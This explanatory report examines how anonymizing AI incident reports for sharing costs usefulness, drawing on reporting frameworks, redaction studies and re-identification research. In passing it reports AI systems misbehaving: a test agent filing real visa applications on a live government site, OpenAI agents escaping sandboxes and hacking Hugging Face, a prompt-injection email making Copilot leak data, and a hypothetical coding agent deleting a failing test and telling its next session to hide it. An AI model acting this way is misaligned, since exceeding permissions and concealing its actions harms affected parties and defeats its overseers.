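# How Much Useful Information Survives When AI Incident Reports Are Anonymized for Sharing

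## What an AI incident report contains and who uses it

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorization. Developers, companies that deploy AI systems, users, journalists and researchers all write them. The practice comes from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other industries that study their accidents to avoid repeating them. These industries also study near misses, events that could have become incidents but caused no harm. Before a report leaves the organization that produced it, someone usually removes or blurs some of its details, a process called sanitization. De-identification is the part of sanitization that hides who reported the event, who was harmed or whose system failed.

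Institutions disagree about which events count as incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reserves the word "incident" for events that led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to such harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for AI developers from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, instead defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set.

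An episode at the AI company Anthropic falls between the two definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, so harm in the OECD's sense is hard to find, but Hoefer thinks the event looks a lot like a control incident.

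### The parts of a full report

A complete report on the visa applications would begin with what the system did, whom it harmed and how badly. It would then give dates, and one is rarely enough. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A form with a single date box would omit the two months in which nobody noticed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, propose a template with separate boxes for start, detection and end, each of which the reporter marks as known, estimated or unknown. They also observe that the European Commission's template asks for an end date without defining it, so one reporter may enter the day engineers fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

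A full report also gives the AI model's name, exact version and configuration. The configuration includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and filters its inputs and outputs) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Prompts and agent logs record what the user asked, which pages or files the agent read, the reasoning it wrote out and every action it took. A list of permissions shows which tools and accounts the agent could use and whose credentials gave it access.

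Investigators want all this because incidents can have very different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces them to how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Reasoning traces and action logs can be relevant to all three, while records about tools are relevant only to the circumstances. Even this demanding proposal involves some sanitization. The report would include the exact version, harmless runtime settings, tool descriptions and redacted logs, while developers would keep the complete logs, training details and change histories for investigators who ask.

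The remaining parts are detection, cause, fix and identities. The detection entry describes how somebody noticed the problem, so another organization can check whether its own monitoring would have caught the same thing. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The cause is usually reported late. The Commission's form initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving root causes to a final report, whereas the OECD's form offers categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse from the start. The entry on the fix describes what changed and whether anyone checked that it worked. Identities include the reporter, the developer, the deployer and the people harmed.

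Actual forms may require much less. To build the OECD's common reporting framework, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of these 29 criteria are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the event, severity, type of harm, supporting material, and information about the submitter. The date, the country, the system's name and version, the organization behind it, and the steps to reproduce the incident are all optional, so a valid report can identify its submitter without identifying the AI system. These fields are optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to file, and a bystander seldom knows a version number. National authorities can make more fields mandatory, but none of the 29 criteria is specifically for prompts or logs.

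### Four uses and what each one needs

Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences between forms to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for. One long-standing division is between learning from failures and holding someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that few reporting systems manage both, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candor that learning depends on. Even readers who only want to learn may have different aims, such as detecting the same event elsewhere, repairing the same flaw, preventing the whole class of failure, or counting incidents to set policy.

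Detection is the most urgent use of an incident report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Anyone running a similar platform would want to know whether the agents had accessed theirs too. To check, they would first need the times of the attack, the traces the agents left, such as internet addresses and account names, and some idea of how Hugging Face noticed, while the root cause could come later.

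Repair needs the most detail of the four. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let an email with hidden instructions make it reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories described what happened but omitted the material needed to establish how and why the assistant complied. An outsider can infer that the scaffolding failed to filter the email, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's or distinguished them and followed them anyway. Those two failures would probably need different repairs. To find out which occurred, and to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change log for the patch.

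An incident report can help developers prevent similar incidents with very little detail, as long as it includes the trigger, the agent's relevant permission and the action it took. In the visa case, a practice website failed to load, so an agent with internet access looked for the real one and used it. That description omits the company, model, date and prompt, but a developer who reads it can still block live websites from their test environments. A report that said only "an AI agent submitted forms in error" would not help anyone prevent a repeat.

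Counting incidents across many reports requires the same few fields, filled in the same way every time, and logs are of little use for it. It also requires a way to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in the United States, in which air traffic employees supplied 7% of all reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7% that had also come in from other sources. If each source had blurred the date and place before filing, matching those records would have been much harder, and some collisions might have been counted twice.

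The table below rates how far each use depends on each part. The ratings are judgments about what each job demands, not measurements.

| Part of the report | Detection | Repair | Prevention | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and harm | helps | helps | essential | essential |
| Dates | essential | helps | minor | essential |
| Model and version | helps | essential | minor | helps |
| System configuration | minor | essential | helps | minor |
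| Prompts and agent logs | essential | essential | helps | minor |
| Permissions and tools | helps | essential | essential | minor |
| How someone detected it | essential | minor | helps | minor |
| Cause | minor | essential | essential | helps |
| Fix | minor | essential | helps | minor |
| Identities | helps | minor | minor | helps |

### Why reporters take things out

Privacy is the most familiar reason to remove details from a report before sharing it. Prompts and logs can contain whatever a user typed or an agent opened, including names, medical details and browsing history, and the people harmed may not want strangers to recognize them. Trade secrets are mostly in the system prompt, scaffolding, training methods and change history. Naming the company, the product or sometimes the customer can hurt reputations. Security reviewers look for anything an attacker could reuse, such as a working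 malicious prompt, steps to reproduce the failure or a flaw that others have not yet patched.

Of these motives for redaction, liability does the most harm to prevention, even when the cuts are short. Hoefer writes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. These details help people trying to prevent the next incident, but they could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. A privacy officer can remove every name from the visa report and still leave the full explanation of what caused the incident, while a lawyer worried about a lawsuit will want to cut the detection date, the cause and the failed safeguard.

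The motives for removing information also overlap. A single log can contain a customer's name, a proprietary prompt and a reusable exploit, and the quickest way to remove all three is to leave out the whole log.

### Where the reports go

Public databases draw largely on the news. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for instance, identifies incidents from reputable media outlets in real time. Sanitization removes little from these reports because the journalists mostly never had the logs. Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, system details and tool information as missing from such collections, including the volunteer-run AI Incident Database.

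Companies also exchange information in confidence, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs one such exchange. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what the exchange covers: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), threats such as attack methods and technical traces of attacks, and dangerous capabilities. A model that files visa applications on its own initiative does not obviously fit any of these categories. The Forum keeps the exchange separate from mandatory reporting and advises against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. Some companies would presumably not tell competitors about a failure if doing so also meant reporting it to a regulator.

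Mandatory reports go to authorities, and the law sets the threshold for reporting. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the European Union's AI Office, which receives reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models under the EU AI Act. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. California's SB 53 also mandates reports, but state officials said the hack fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

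A single event can be reported through several of these channels in different versions. The American guidance ends with three separate reporting practices: coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face hack when it published a technical report, let an outside group investigate, and notified the EU. The official American system is unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as work still to do.

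### Data that is easy to analyze and data that carries meaning

Better forms would not solve the problem, because the detail that makes data meaningful often makes it harder to analyze. Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes analyzable data, which is consistent, structured and clearly defined, from meaningful data, which captures what readers need for their purpose. Context and detail help people understand an event deeply or notice something new, but they are often hard to organize neatly.

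Frase and Dixon give an example from banking. Under a 1970 American law, banks must file a highly structured Currency Transaction Report for any transaction above $10,000. These reports are easy to analyze, but criminals learned to move money without triggering them. A later amendment added the Suspicious Activity Report, which has free-text fields, categories that the Treasury updates as new trends appear, and room for pages of background. Frase and Dixon call it messier and harder to analyze, but much better at catching new kinds of crime.

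Sanitization tends to reduce an AI incident report to its structured fields. Reviewers leave a ticked box for "financial harm" alone because it rarely contains a customer's name or a working exploit. They cut those details from the narrative and attachments. The sanitized report can still look complete because every required field has an entry.

Structure is also useful. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* notes that the main public databases use conflicting definitions of incidents and harms, which makes their contents hard to compare. Adding more narrative would not fix that. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers.

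Some distinctions between incidents appear only in the details. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents that involved the same autonomous vehicle and caused similar harms. Unexpected braking led to one, and a misidentified stop sign led to the other. A scheme that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause may file both as the same kind of collision. The collision count would still be correct, but it would not help an engineer working on stop sign recognition. Each part of an AI incident report raises the same question of which uses remain possible after a reporter removes it.

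## How details are removed and what each removal costs the reader

How much information a reader loses depends on which details a reviewer removes and how. In an invented example, a software company sells dental clinics an AI agent that manages appointments. On March 3, 2026, Dana Ruiz, a clerk at Northgate Dental, asks the agent to cancel the next day's bookings. Her request comes from the internet address 203.0.113.77. The agent is version 4.2.0.1, with a setting called "shared memory" switched on. It cancels 16 bookings at Hillview Dental, another of the company's customers. The company wants to warn others who run similar agents without exposing either clinic.

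### The methods

The simplest method is deletion, in which a reviewer blanks a field or replaces it with a fixed marker such as "[REDACTED]". Suppose one clinic made a request and the agent wrongly cancelled bookings at another. With both names deleted, the log reads that [REDACTED] made a request and the agent cancelled bookings at [REDACTED]. Readers don't need the clinics' names, but without knowing that the names differ, they could mistake the fault for a routine cancellation.

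Consistent pseudonyms avoid this problem. If the reviewer writes "Clinic A" wherever Northgate appears and "Clinic B" wherever Hillview appears, readers can still see that the agent acted on the wrong customer. Using a new random name at each occurrence would be worse than deleting the names, because even the requests that worked would seem to have affected the wrong clinic. The reviewer also has to decide whether to keep pseudonyms the same across reports, which lets readers notice that one clinic was affected twice but makes that clinic easier to trace.

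Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0003* (2026), a provisional design for AI agents that process vulnerability reports at the Apache Software Foundation, uses pseudonyms of this wider kind. A script replaces the name of a third party mentioned in a report with a token such as N-a3f9d2. The N stands for "name", and the other characters come from a hash, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input. Volunteers on different computers therefore get the same token for the same name without sharing a list of names. However, anyone who suspects a particular name can run the same calculation and check whether the tokens match. Each volunteer keeps a private file that maps tokens back to names, and the software restores the real names only in outgoing messages that need them.

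Generalization replaces a detail with a broader one that is still true. "Version 4.2.0.1 with shared memory" becomes "an appointment-booking agent", and March 3 becomes the first quarter of 2026. More readers have to wonder whether the report applies to them, and a reader looking for the same error has to search 90 days of logs instead of one. Broad dates can also hide delays. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and its detection two months later would both fall in the third quarter.

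One way to anonymize an internet address is truncation, which sets its last bits to zero. An ordinary (IPv4) address has 32 bits, written as four eight-bit numbers. Zeroing the last eight bits turns 203.0.113.77 and the 255 other addresses that begin with 203.0.113 into 203.0.113.0, so a reader can identify the network but not the machine.

Prefix-preserving encryption replaces each IP address with a different one, but if two addresses share their first 27 bits, so do their replacements. For example, 203.0.113.77 and 203.0.113.80 might become 87.14.201.9 and 87.14.201.20. Readers can count the machines and see that they are on one network, but they cannot look up or block the real addresses. Ribeiro, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Analyzing Privacy in Enterprise Packet Trace Anonymization*, call these shared prefixes an important part of what makes network traffic records useful, and also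 a source of vulnerabilities.

A language model can rewrite the whole passage. It might return: "A clerk at a small healthcare provider asked a scheduling agent to cancel appointments, and the agent cancelled another customer's." Rewriting can remove indirect hints that a search for names would miss. However, the new text has no visible gaps, so readers cannot tell which details the model dropped, made vaguer or got wrong.

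### Aggregation and Clio

Aggregation merges many records into counts or themes, so the vendor might publish only that its agents acted on the wrong customer 14 times in a quarter. Anthropic built a large system of this kind, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private information. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, which a model titles, describes and arranges into a hierarchy. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

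In one example, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor when calling a particular function to fine-tune a language model. The summary kept the processor problem but left out the function. The lowest-level cluster was about technical guidance on developing language models, and the highest-level cluster was about explaining concepts and solving problems in diverse fields. An engineer with the same problem could use the summary, might get a hint from the lowest-level cluster, and would learn nothing from the highest.

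This process preserves how common each topic is, but it loses rare events. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the distribution with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, mentions 50 chats as a possible minimum for a cluster. That minimum would discard all 20 of the visa applications that an Anthropic model filed by mistake.

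When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company evidently needs more than aggregates to act on a particular case.

### What a detail is worth

The useful information in a report is whatever leads a reader to act better. Decision theorists call its worth the value of information, and measure it as the amount by which the report lowers a reader's expected loss, assuming the reader acts as well as possible both with and without it. By this measure, a detail has no value if every reader would have done the same thing without it, even if it is true and interesting.

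Suppose that 5% of the companies that read about the booking agent have the same flaw. Checking for it costs $20,000, including the repair, and always works. Leaving the flaw in place costs $200,000. Without a report, the expected loss is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000. This is less than the price of a check, so no company checks.

The full report gives the configuration, version 4.2.0.1 with shared memory on. Suppose 8% of readers run it, and 60% of those have the flaw. For the readers who run it, a check is worth buying because it costs $20,000 and avoids an expected loss of $120,000. The other 92% still do nothing. The report is therefore worth 0.08 × ($120,000 − $20,000), or $8,000 per reader.

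Suppose the reviewer generalizes the configuration to "appointment-booking agents". This description fits 25% of readers, of whom 18% have the flaw. Those readers should still check, since 18% of $200,000 is $36,000, which exceeds the $20,000 cost of checking. But the report is worth only 0.25 × ($36,000 − $20,000), or $4,000 per reader. If the reviewer also removes the product class, every reader again has a 5% chance of having the flaw, so nobody checks and the report is worth nothing to them. It may still help a regulator count incidents.

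| Version of the report | Cost of checks, per reader | Loss from flaws left in place, per reader | Value, per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | $0 | $10,000 | – |
| Names the configuration | $1,600 | $400 | $8,000 |
| Names only the product class | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Names neither | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

Of the 5% of readers whose systems have the flaw, 90% match the vaguer report, compared with 96% for the full one. Most of the lost value comes from unnecessary checks, which a quarter of readers now run, up from 8%.

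A report can also contain information but have no value to its readers. A check is worth buying only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 10%, the ratio of $20,000 to $200,000. If the reviewer chose a category that covered half of all readers, and 9.5% of that half had the flaw, those readers would learn that their risk was nearly twice the average but would still be right not to buy the check.

Generalizing the details removes a smaller share of the report's value when checks are cheaper. If a check cost $5,000, every reader would check even without a report, so the report would be useful mainly for letting most of them skip the check. The full version would then be worth $4,200 per reader and the vaguer one $2,750, a loss of about a third instead of half.

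A sanitized report can have negative value. If a careless rewrite named the wrong configuration, and a different 8% of readers ran it, those readers would pay for checks that almost never found anything. The loss would be about $1,600 per reader, and the companies with the flaw would get no warning.

In practice, experiments usually measure a proxy for the value of the reader's decision, such as how many attacks a detector still catches after details are removed, how many questions a reader still answers correctly, or how many faults an engineer can still repair.

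### Network records

Network operators faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because researchers wanted their traffic records and the operators had users to protect. In *The Risk-Utility Tradeoff for IP Address Truncation*, Burkhart, Brauckhoff and colleagues (2009) tested whether a detector could still tell attacks from normal traffic after they truncated the addresses by up to 20 bits. They obtained three weeks of unaltered records from the Swiss academic network, covering 43.2 billion flows, each summarizing traffic between two machines. They labeled the data by hand in 15-minute intervals and tested the detector on 1,305 normal intervals and 571 in which someone was scanning for machines or flooding a target with traffic. On their scale, a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5.

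The effect depended on which statistic the detector used. One version counted the distinct addresses in each interval, and cutting only four bits more than halved the number of attacks it detected at a false alarm rate of 5%. Another version used entropy, which measures how evenly traffic is spread over addresses. For addresses inside the Swiss network, it scored 0.94 after eight bits were cut and 0.87 after twelve. For outside addresses, cutting even 20 bits made no difference.

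Entropy survives truncation because a flood aimed at one machine is also aimed at that machine's block of addresses, so traffic stays concentrated. Outside addresses can be truncated further than inside ones because the records contain few machines from any one outside block, so merging them changes little. Removing eight bits also gave substantial protection, since somebody trying to guess which inside machine a truncated address stood for would be right about 3.5% of the time. Burkhart and colleagues warn that how far inside addresses can be truncated depends heavily on the size of the network.

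Anonymization disrupts a detector much more when the detector looks for exact patterns. In *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, Lakkaraju and Slagell (2007) ran Snort, a widely used program that compares traffic with a list of known attack signatures, on one day of simulated traffic from an American military test. Snort raised 81 alerts. They then altered one field at a time, in 152 combinations of field and method, and ran Snort again after each change.

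Lakkaraju and Slagell found that anonymizing most fields did not affect the alerts from Snort, an intrusion detection system. Snort raised the same 81 alerts whether or not they hid hardware addresses, checksums or the fractions of a second in timestamps. But when they altered the internet addresses, the connection flags or the TCP port numbers (which indicate the service a machine is using), Snort missed between 72 and 78 of the 81 alerts on average. They concluded that the choice of field matters more than the choice of method. Prefix-preserving encryption, the least destructive treatment of source addresses, preserved only nine of the original alerts, no more than wiping the addresses did, and produced 1,005 false ones.

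The worst results came from methods that replaced every port number with zero, because Snort has a rule that treats traffic on port zero as suspicious. With every destination port set to zero, Snort raised 923,033 alerts. Random port numbers produced only 18, so a different placeholder would have avoided nearly all of these alerts, though not the missed attacks. The traffic was artificial and Snort's default rules determined which fields mattered, so the exact numbers would not carry over to another detector.

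The two experiments are consistent with the division between counting and detection in AI incident reports. Someone studying trends over millions of records can adapt to blurred addresses, but a company checking whether a particular attacker visited its servers needs the exact address, which no statistical method will recover.

### Written accounts

Rewriting by a language model can improve both privacy and readability. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses two models. One infers personal facts about a text's author, such as age, occupation or location, and explains which clues it used. The other edits those clues, and the process repeats for several rounds. This method can catch clues that a search for names would miss. For example, a comment about walking over to see the "left shark" after an exam reveals the writer's location to anyone who connects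 it to the 2015 Super Bowl and knows where the game was played.

Researchers tested anonymization by GPT-4, which rewrote the comments of 426 Reddit users over several rounds. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the personal facts from the original comments, 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the sensitive words, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. In a separate test with artificial comments, 50 people rated readability and preservation of meaning from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores between 0 and 1. The rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for meaning, while the masked ones scored 0.38 and 0.47. The score for meaning fell with further rewriting, from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

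An incident report could score well on both scales and still be useless. If a model changed "shared memory" to "a configuration option", the booking report would read just as smoothly and most people would say it kept its meaning, but it would have lost at least half its value. Staab and colleagues think traditional masking suits legal documents and patient records, where people need to be sure that the text has not been altered in any other way. It probably also suits incident reports that engineers will use for repairs.

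Organizations such as Apache now have agents process their reports, so it also matters how well language models can read sanitized text. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* by giving five models questions from eleven benchmarks, first intact and then with consistent placeholders for names, places, amounts and similar details. Average scores fell by 2.3 percentage points for the weakest model and by 6.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two strongest.

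They also compared methods of removing details, using GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, the model scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with consistent placeholders, 0.58 when a general category replaced each detail, and 0.52 when a single fixed marker replaced every detail. Some of that gap may be an artifact of the scoring, because a grading program can convert a numbered placeholder in an answer back into the original name but cannot do the same with "[REDACTED]". The order still makes sense, since a reader who cannot tell two people apart cannot work out which of them did what.

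On RGB, a benchmark in which models answer questions from supplied documents, consistent placeholders lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.32. An example from another benchmark suggests why. A question stated that the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40 and asked what had happened. When placeholders replaced both prices, the model answered that the euro had lost value. The placeholders showed that the prices differed but not which was higher. Warning the model that the text was anonymized did not help. The models tested are old by late-2026 standards, but a better one could not have recovered the prices either.

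Pseudonyms show whether two mentions refer to the same thing, but they hide actual values. They work for clinics, accounts and people, where readers mostly need to tell one from another, but work poorly for versions, dates, amounts and settings, where readers need the value to decide what to do. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy can meet every requirement for privacy and usefulness.

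### Agent logs

The best evidence about AI incidents comes from an experiment that tested whether a program could repair faults using sanitized logs. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built three artificial workflows that process data for several customers and introduced faults such as incomplete scans, altered amounts and records from the wrong customer. They sanitized the log of each run in 15 ways. A diagnostic program read each sanitized log and could propose a small change to the configuration. The researchers then applied any proposed change, ran the workflow again and compared the output with the correct answer.

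One case closely resembles the booking incident. A workflow delivered 16 records belonging to customer B instead of 64 belonging to customer A. When the researchers masked or deleted the customers' identities, the program could no longer detect the mismatch and left the wrong output unchanged. Consistent pseudonyms solved the problem, and so did what Xu and colleagues call comparison facts. In this method, the exporting software compares the identities before removing them and records the result, in this case that none of the records belonged to the requested customer.

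| What the diagnostic program received | Correct outputs from 210 faulty runs |
|---|---|
| The full log | 210 |
| Consistent pseudonyms | 210 |
| Comparison facts | 210 |
| Masking by Presidio, a tool that detects personal information | 184 |
| Masking by search patterns | 140 |
| Deletion of identity and content fields | 140 |
| Only counts, settings and similar metadata | 115 |

A program that did nothing would have scored 20, because some faults happened to leave the output correct. When details were removed with search patterns or by deleting fields, the program missed all 60 faults involving the wrong customer's data and ten of the 30 involving altered amounts. Its success with other kinds of faults, such as incomplete scans, hardly changed.

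Masking did not even protect privacy well. After the search patterns were applied, an attacker could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 runs, for reasons explained in the next section. Some other removals did not make the facts less useful for repair. The researchers removed seven counts of rows and similar quantities from the comparison facts to block an attack that relied on them, and the program still repaired every fault.

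With comparison facts, unlike pseudonyms, the exporter must anticipate the reader's questions. Because the original program and the comparison facts use much the same vocabulary, Xu and colleagues also tested an independently written program on 42 faulty runs. It produced correct outputs for all 42 with pseudonyms and for 39 with comparison facts. In two of the three failures, the program needed the character that separated a file's columns, a setting nobody had thought to include. People investigating an unfamiliar AI failure would presumably ask many more unexpected questions. Diagnosis was also easier than it would be after a real incident, because the experiment offered a short list of permitted repairs.

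Detecting a failure takes less evidence than finding where it occurred. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis from agent logs, treats a case as unanswerable if the visible records fit more than one cause. By that standard, outsiders could not determine why Microsoft's assistant obeyed the malicious email in the EchoLeak case.

Logs that contain only the output of each step omit each agent's instructions, the history it could see and its configuration. An investigator therefore often cannot tell whether an agent reasoned badly or received bad information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested language models on such logs from teams of agents. The results were close to those of an earlier benchmark, in which models identified the responsible agent slightly more than half the time and the exact step about one time in eight.

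Even a complete log may lack what a reader needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message but not who authorized the recipient or which policy allowed it. For the booking agent, a full technical log might record that shared memory was on but omit who had approved the setting.

Sometimes removing names loses almost no useful information, because the names have little to do with the reader's question. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for working out which agent in a group wrote which part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders barely affected the method's accuracy, except for a small drop in two of the arrangements with six agents.

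Trade secrets are harder to separate from evidence. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) describes a system that rewrites agent logs so that competitors cannot copy the expertise in them. A model reads the company's private instructions and lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks worth protecting. A person removes duplicates from the list, and a model then replaces the passages that reveal those items with vaguer descriptions. It leaves the final answers, the evidence of tool use and the order of events in place.

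Rewriting the logs removed the benefit of copying in these tests. Agents from six models completed 68.0% of the steps in a set of specialized tasks without help, 73.5% with instructions extracted from the original logs, and 67.5% with instructions extracted from the rewritten logs. The rewriting model needed the list of secrets to achieve this. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, logs rewritten without the list still helped the copying agent.

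The rewritten logs kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of what the team counted as audit evidence, such as final answers, tool names and required output fields. These figures measure whether the items were still present, not whether an engineer could use them to find the cause of a failure. An engineer might not be able to, because a badly chosen threshold can be both the cause of an incident and a trade secret that RedAct would try to remove.

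### Over-redaction

Some removals protect nobody, because automated tools detect sensitive details largely by their form, which many harmless strings share. The tool that Deußer and colleagues used was tuned to miss as little as possible. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered placeholders for locations, and the model then chose the wrong answer. In a medical question, it hid three of the four answer choices, which were classes of proteins, as if they were products.

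Security reports contain many internet addresses, CVE numbers and file fingerprints. An internet address may belong to the home of a researcher who tested an attack, or to a vulnerable server that needs fixing. A CVE number is a public label for a known vulnerability and is meant to be shared. A search pattern for 32-character keys, like the one Xu and colleagues tested, would also match a common type of file fingerprint, which is one of the threat indicators defenders most want from each other.

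Apache Magpie's designers considered redacting everything before passing it to any language model, but rejected the idea for two reasons. The security team needs to know who sent a report in order to reply and give credit, and full redaction risked false positives in code excerpts, CVE numbers and the addresses of production servers. Instead, the redactor replaces only the strings that the calling program lists, and the rules exempt the sender, the project's own collaborators and any address that identifies a vulnerable production server.

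This approach relies on whoever makes the list, and any name they forget will stay in the text. Deleting too much also does harm. The booking agent's version number, 4.2.0.1, has the same form as an internet address. A filter that deleted it could reduce the report's value from $8,000 to $4,000 per reader without making either clinic safer.

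## How a stripped report can still be traced to its source

An incident report without names can still identify its source if the remaining details fit only one organization. Working out which one is called re-identification. An analyst starts with every organization the report could describe, compares one detail with public information, and crosses out the organizations that don't match. Those that remain are the anonymity set, and the report could equally well refer to any of them. Each further detail can shrink the set, and if only one organization remains, it is the source.

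In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Coull, Wright and colleagues (2007) studied traffic records that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had released after disguising its internet addresses. They tried to identify the subnet, or block of neighboring addresses, that hosted the website of a security program called Bro. Public address listings showed how large this subnet had to be, and ten of the 29 subnets in the records were that size. Web searches suggested that it contained at least three busy web servers, as six of the 29 did. It also had a machine that handled mail, web pages and file transfers, as two did. Only one subnet met all three conditions, but Coull and colleagues could not confirm that it was the right one.

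The researchers could check their answers in three other sets of records. They ranked the websites of a department at Johns Hopkins University by how often a search engine listed them, ranked the disguised web servers by the variety of their visitors, and matched the two lists. All three matches were correct. Across the networks they studied, they identified 66% to 100% of the important mail servers but only 29% to 50% of the web servers, which were harder to tell apart.

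Identifying one machine can also expose others, because prefix-preserving encryption keeps neighboring addresses together. If addresses were three bits long, the encryption could disguise them in 128 ways, and identifying a single machine would leave 16.

The same weakness explains why masking did so little to protect privacy in the agent logs that Xu and colleagues tested. Search patterns catch strings with a recognizable form, such as email addresses, but miss ordinary facts that differ between customers, such as the number of rows in a file.

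### Eight developers and 8,000 hospitals

A standard called k-anonymity sets a minimum size for the anonymity set. It concerns quasi-identifiers, details that an outsider could look up elsewhere, such as a birth date or a product's release month. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. If k is five, an analyst who matches every detail still has at least five candidates. For a single incident report, the candidates are the organizations that could have been its source.

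Suppose one of eight leading AI developers files an anonymous report. The report describes a coding agent, built on a model released in March, that deleted a failing test and left a note telling its next session not to mention the deletion. Release dates and products are public, and users have posted about agents that leave notes for themselves.

| Developer | Released a model in March | Sells a coding agent | Agents known to leave notes |
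|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no |
| D | no | yes | yes |
| E | no | yes | no |
| F | no | no | yes |
| G | no | no | no |
| H | no | no | no |

The release month narrows the candidates to three developers, the product type to two, and the notes to A alone. No single detail identifies A, but the month and the notes together do, even if a reviewer deletes the product type. To keep five candidates, the reviewer would have to remove all three details, since none fits more than four developers. The report would then contain little more than the fact that some developer's AI system had deleted a test.

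Even a set of two candidates may not hide the source from the reader who matters most, the other candidate. If the reviewer removes only the notes, the report fits both A and B, but B knows it had no such incident and can identify A. The candidates are also rarely equally likely. If A's agent has 90% of the users, most readers will guess A.

A report from one of 8,000 hospitals could include much more detail without identifying its source. If the same proportions of hospitals fitted three unrelated details, about 560 would remain. Even ten details that each halved the set would leave about eight hospitals, whereas one such detail would reduce eight developers to four. Pilots' reports have the same advantage because there are thousands of pilots, and aviation also has rules on confidentiality.

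Specific enough details can identify a source even among a large number of candidates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. A hospital would be just as easy to find if its report mentioned a surgical robot that was the only one of its kind in the state.

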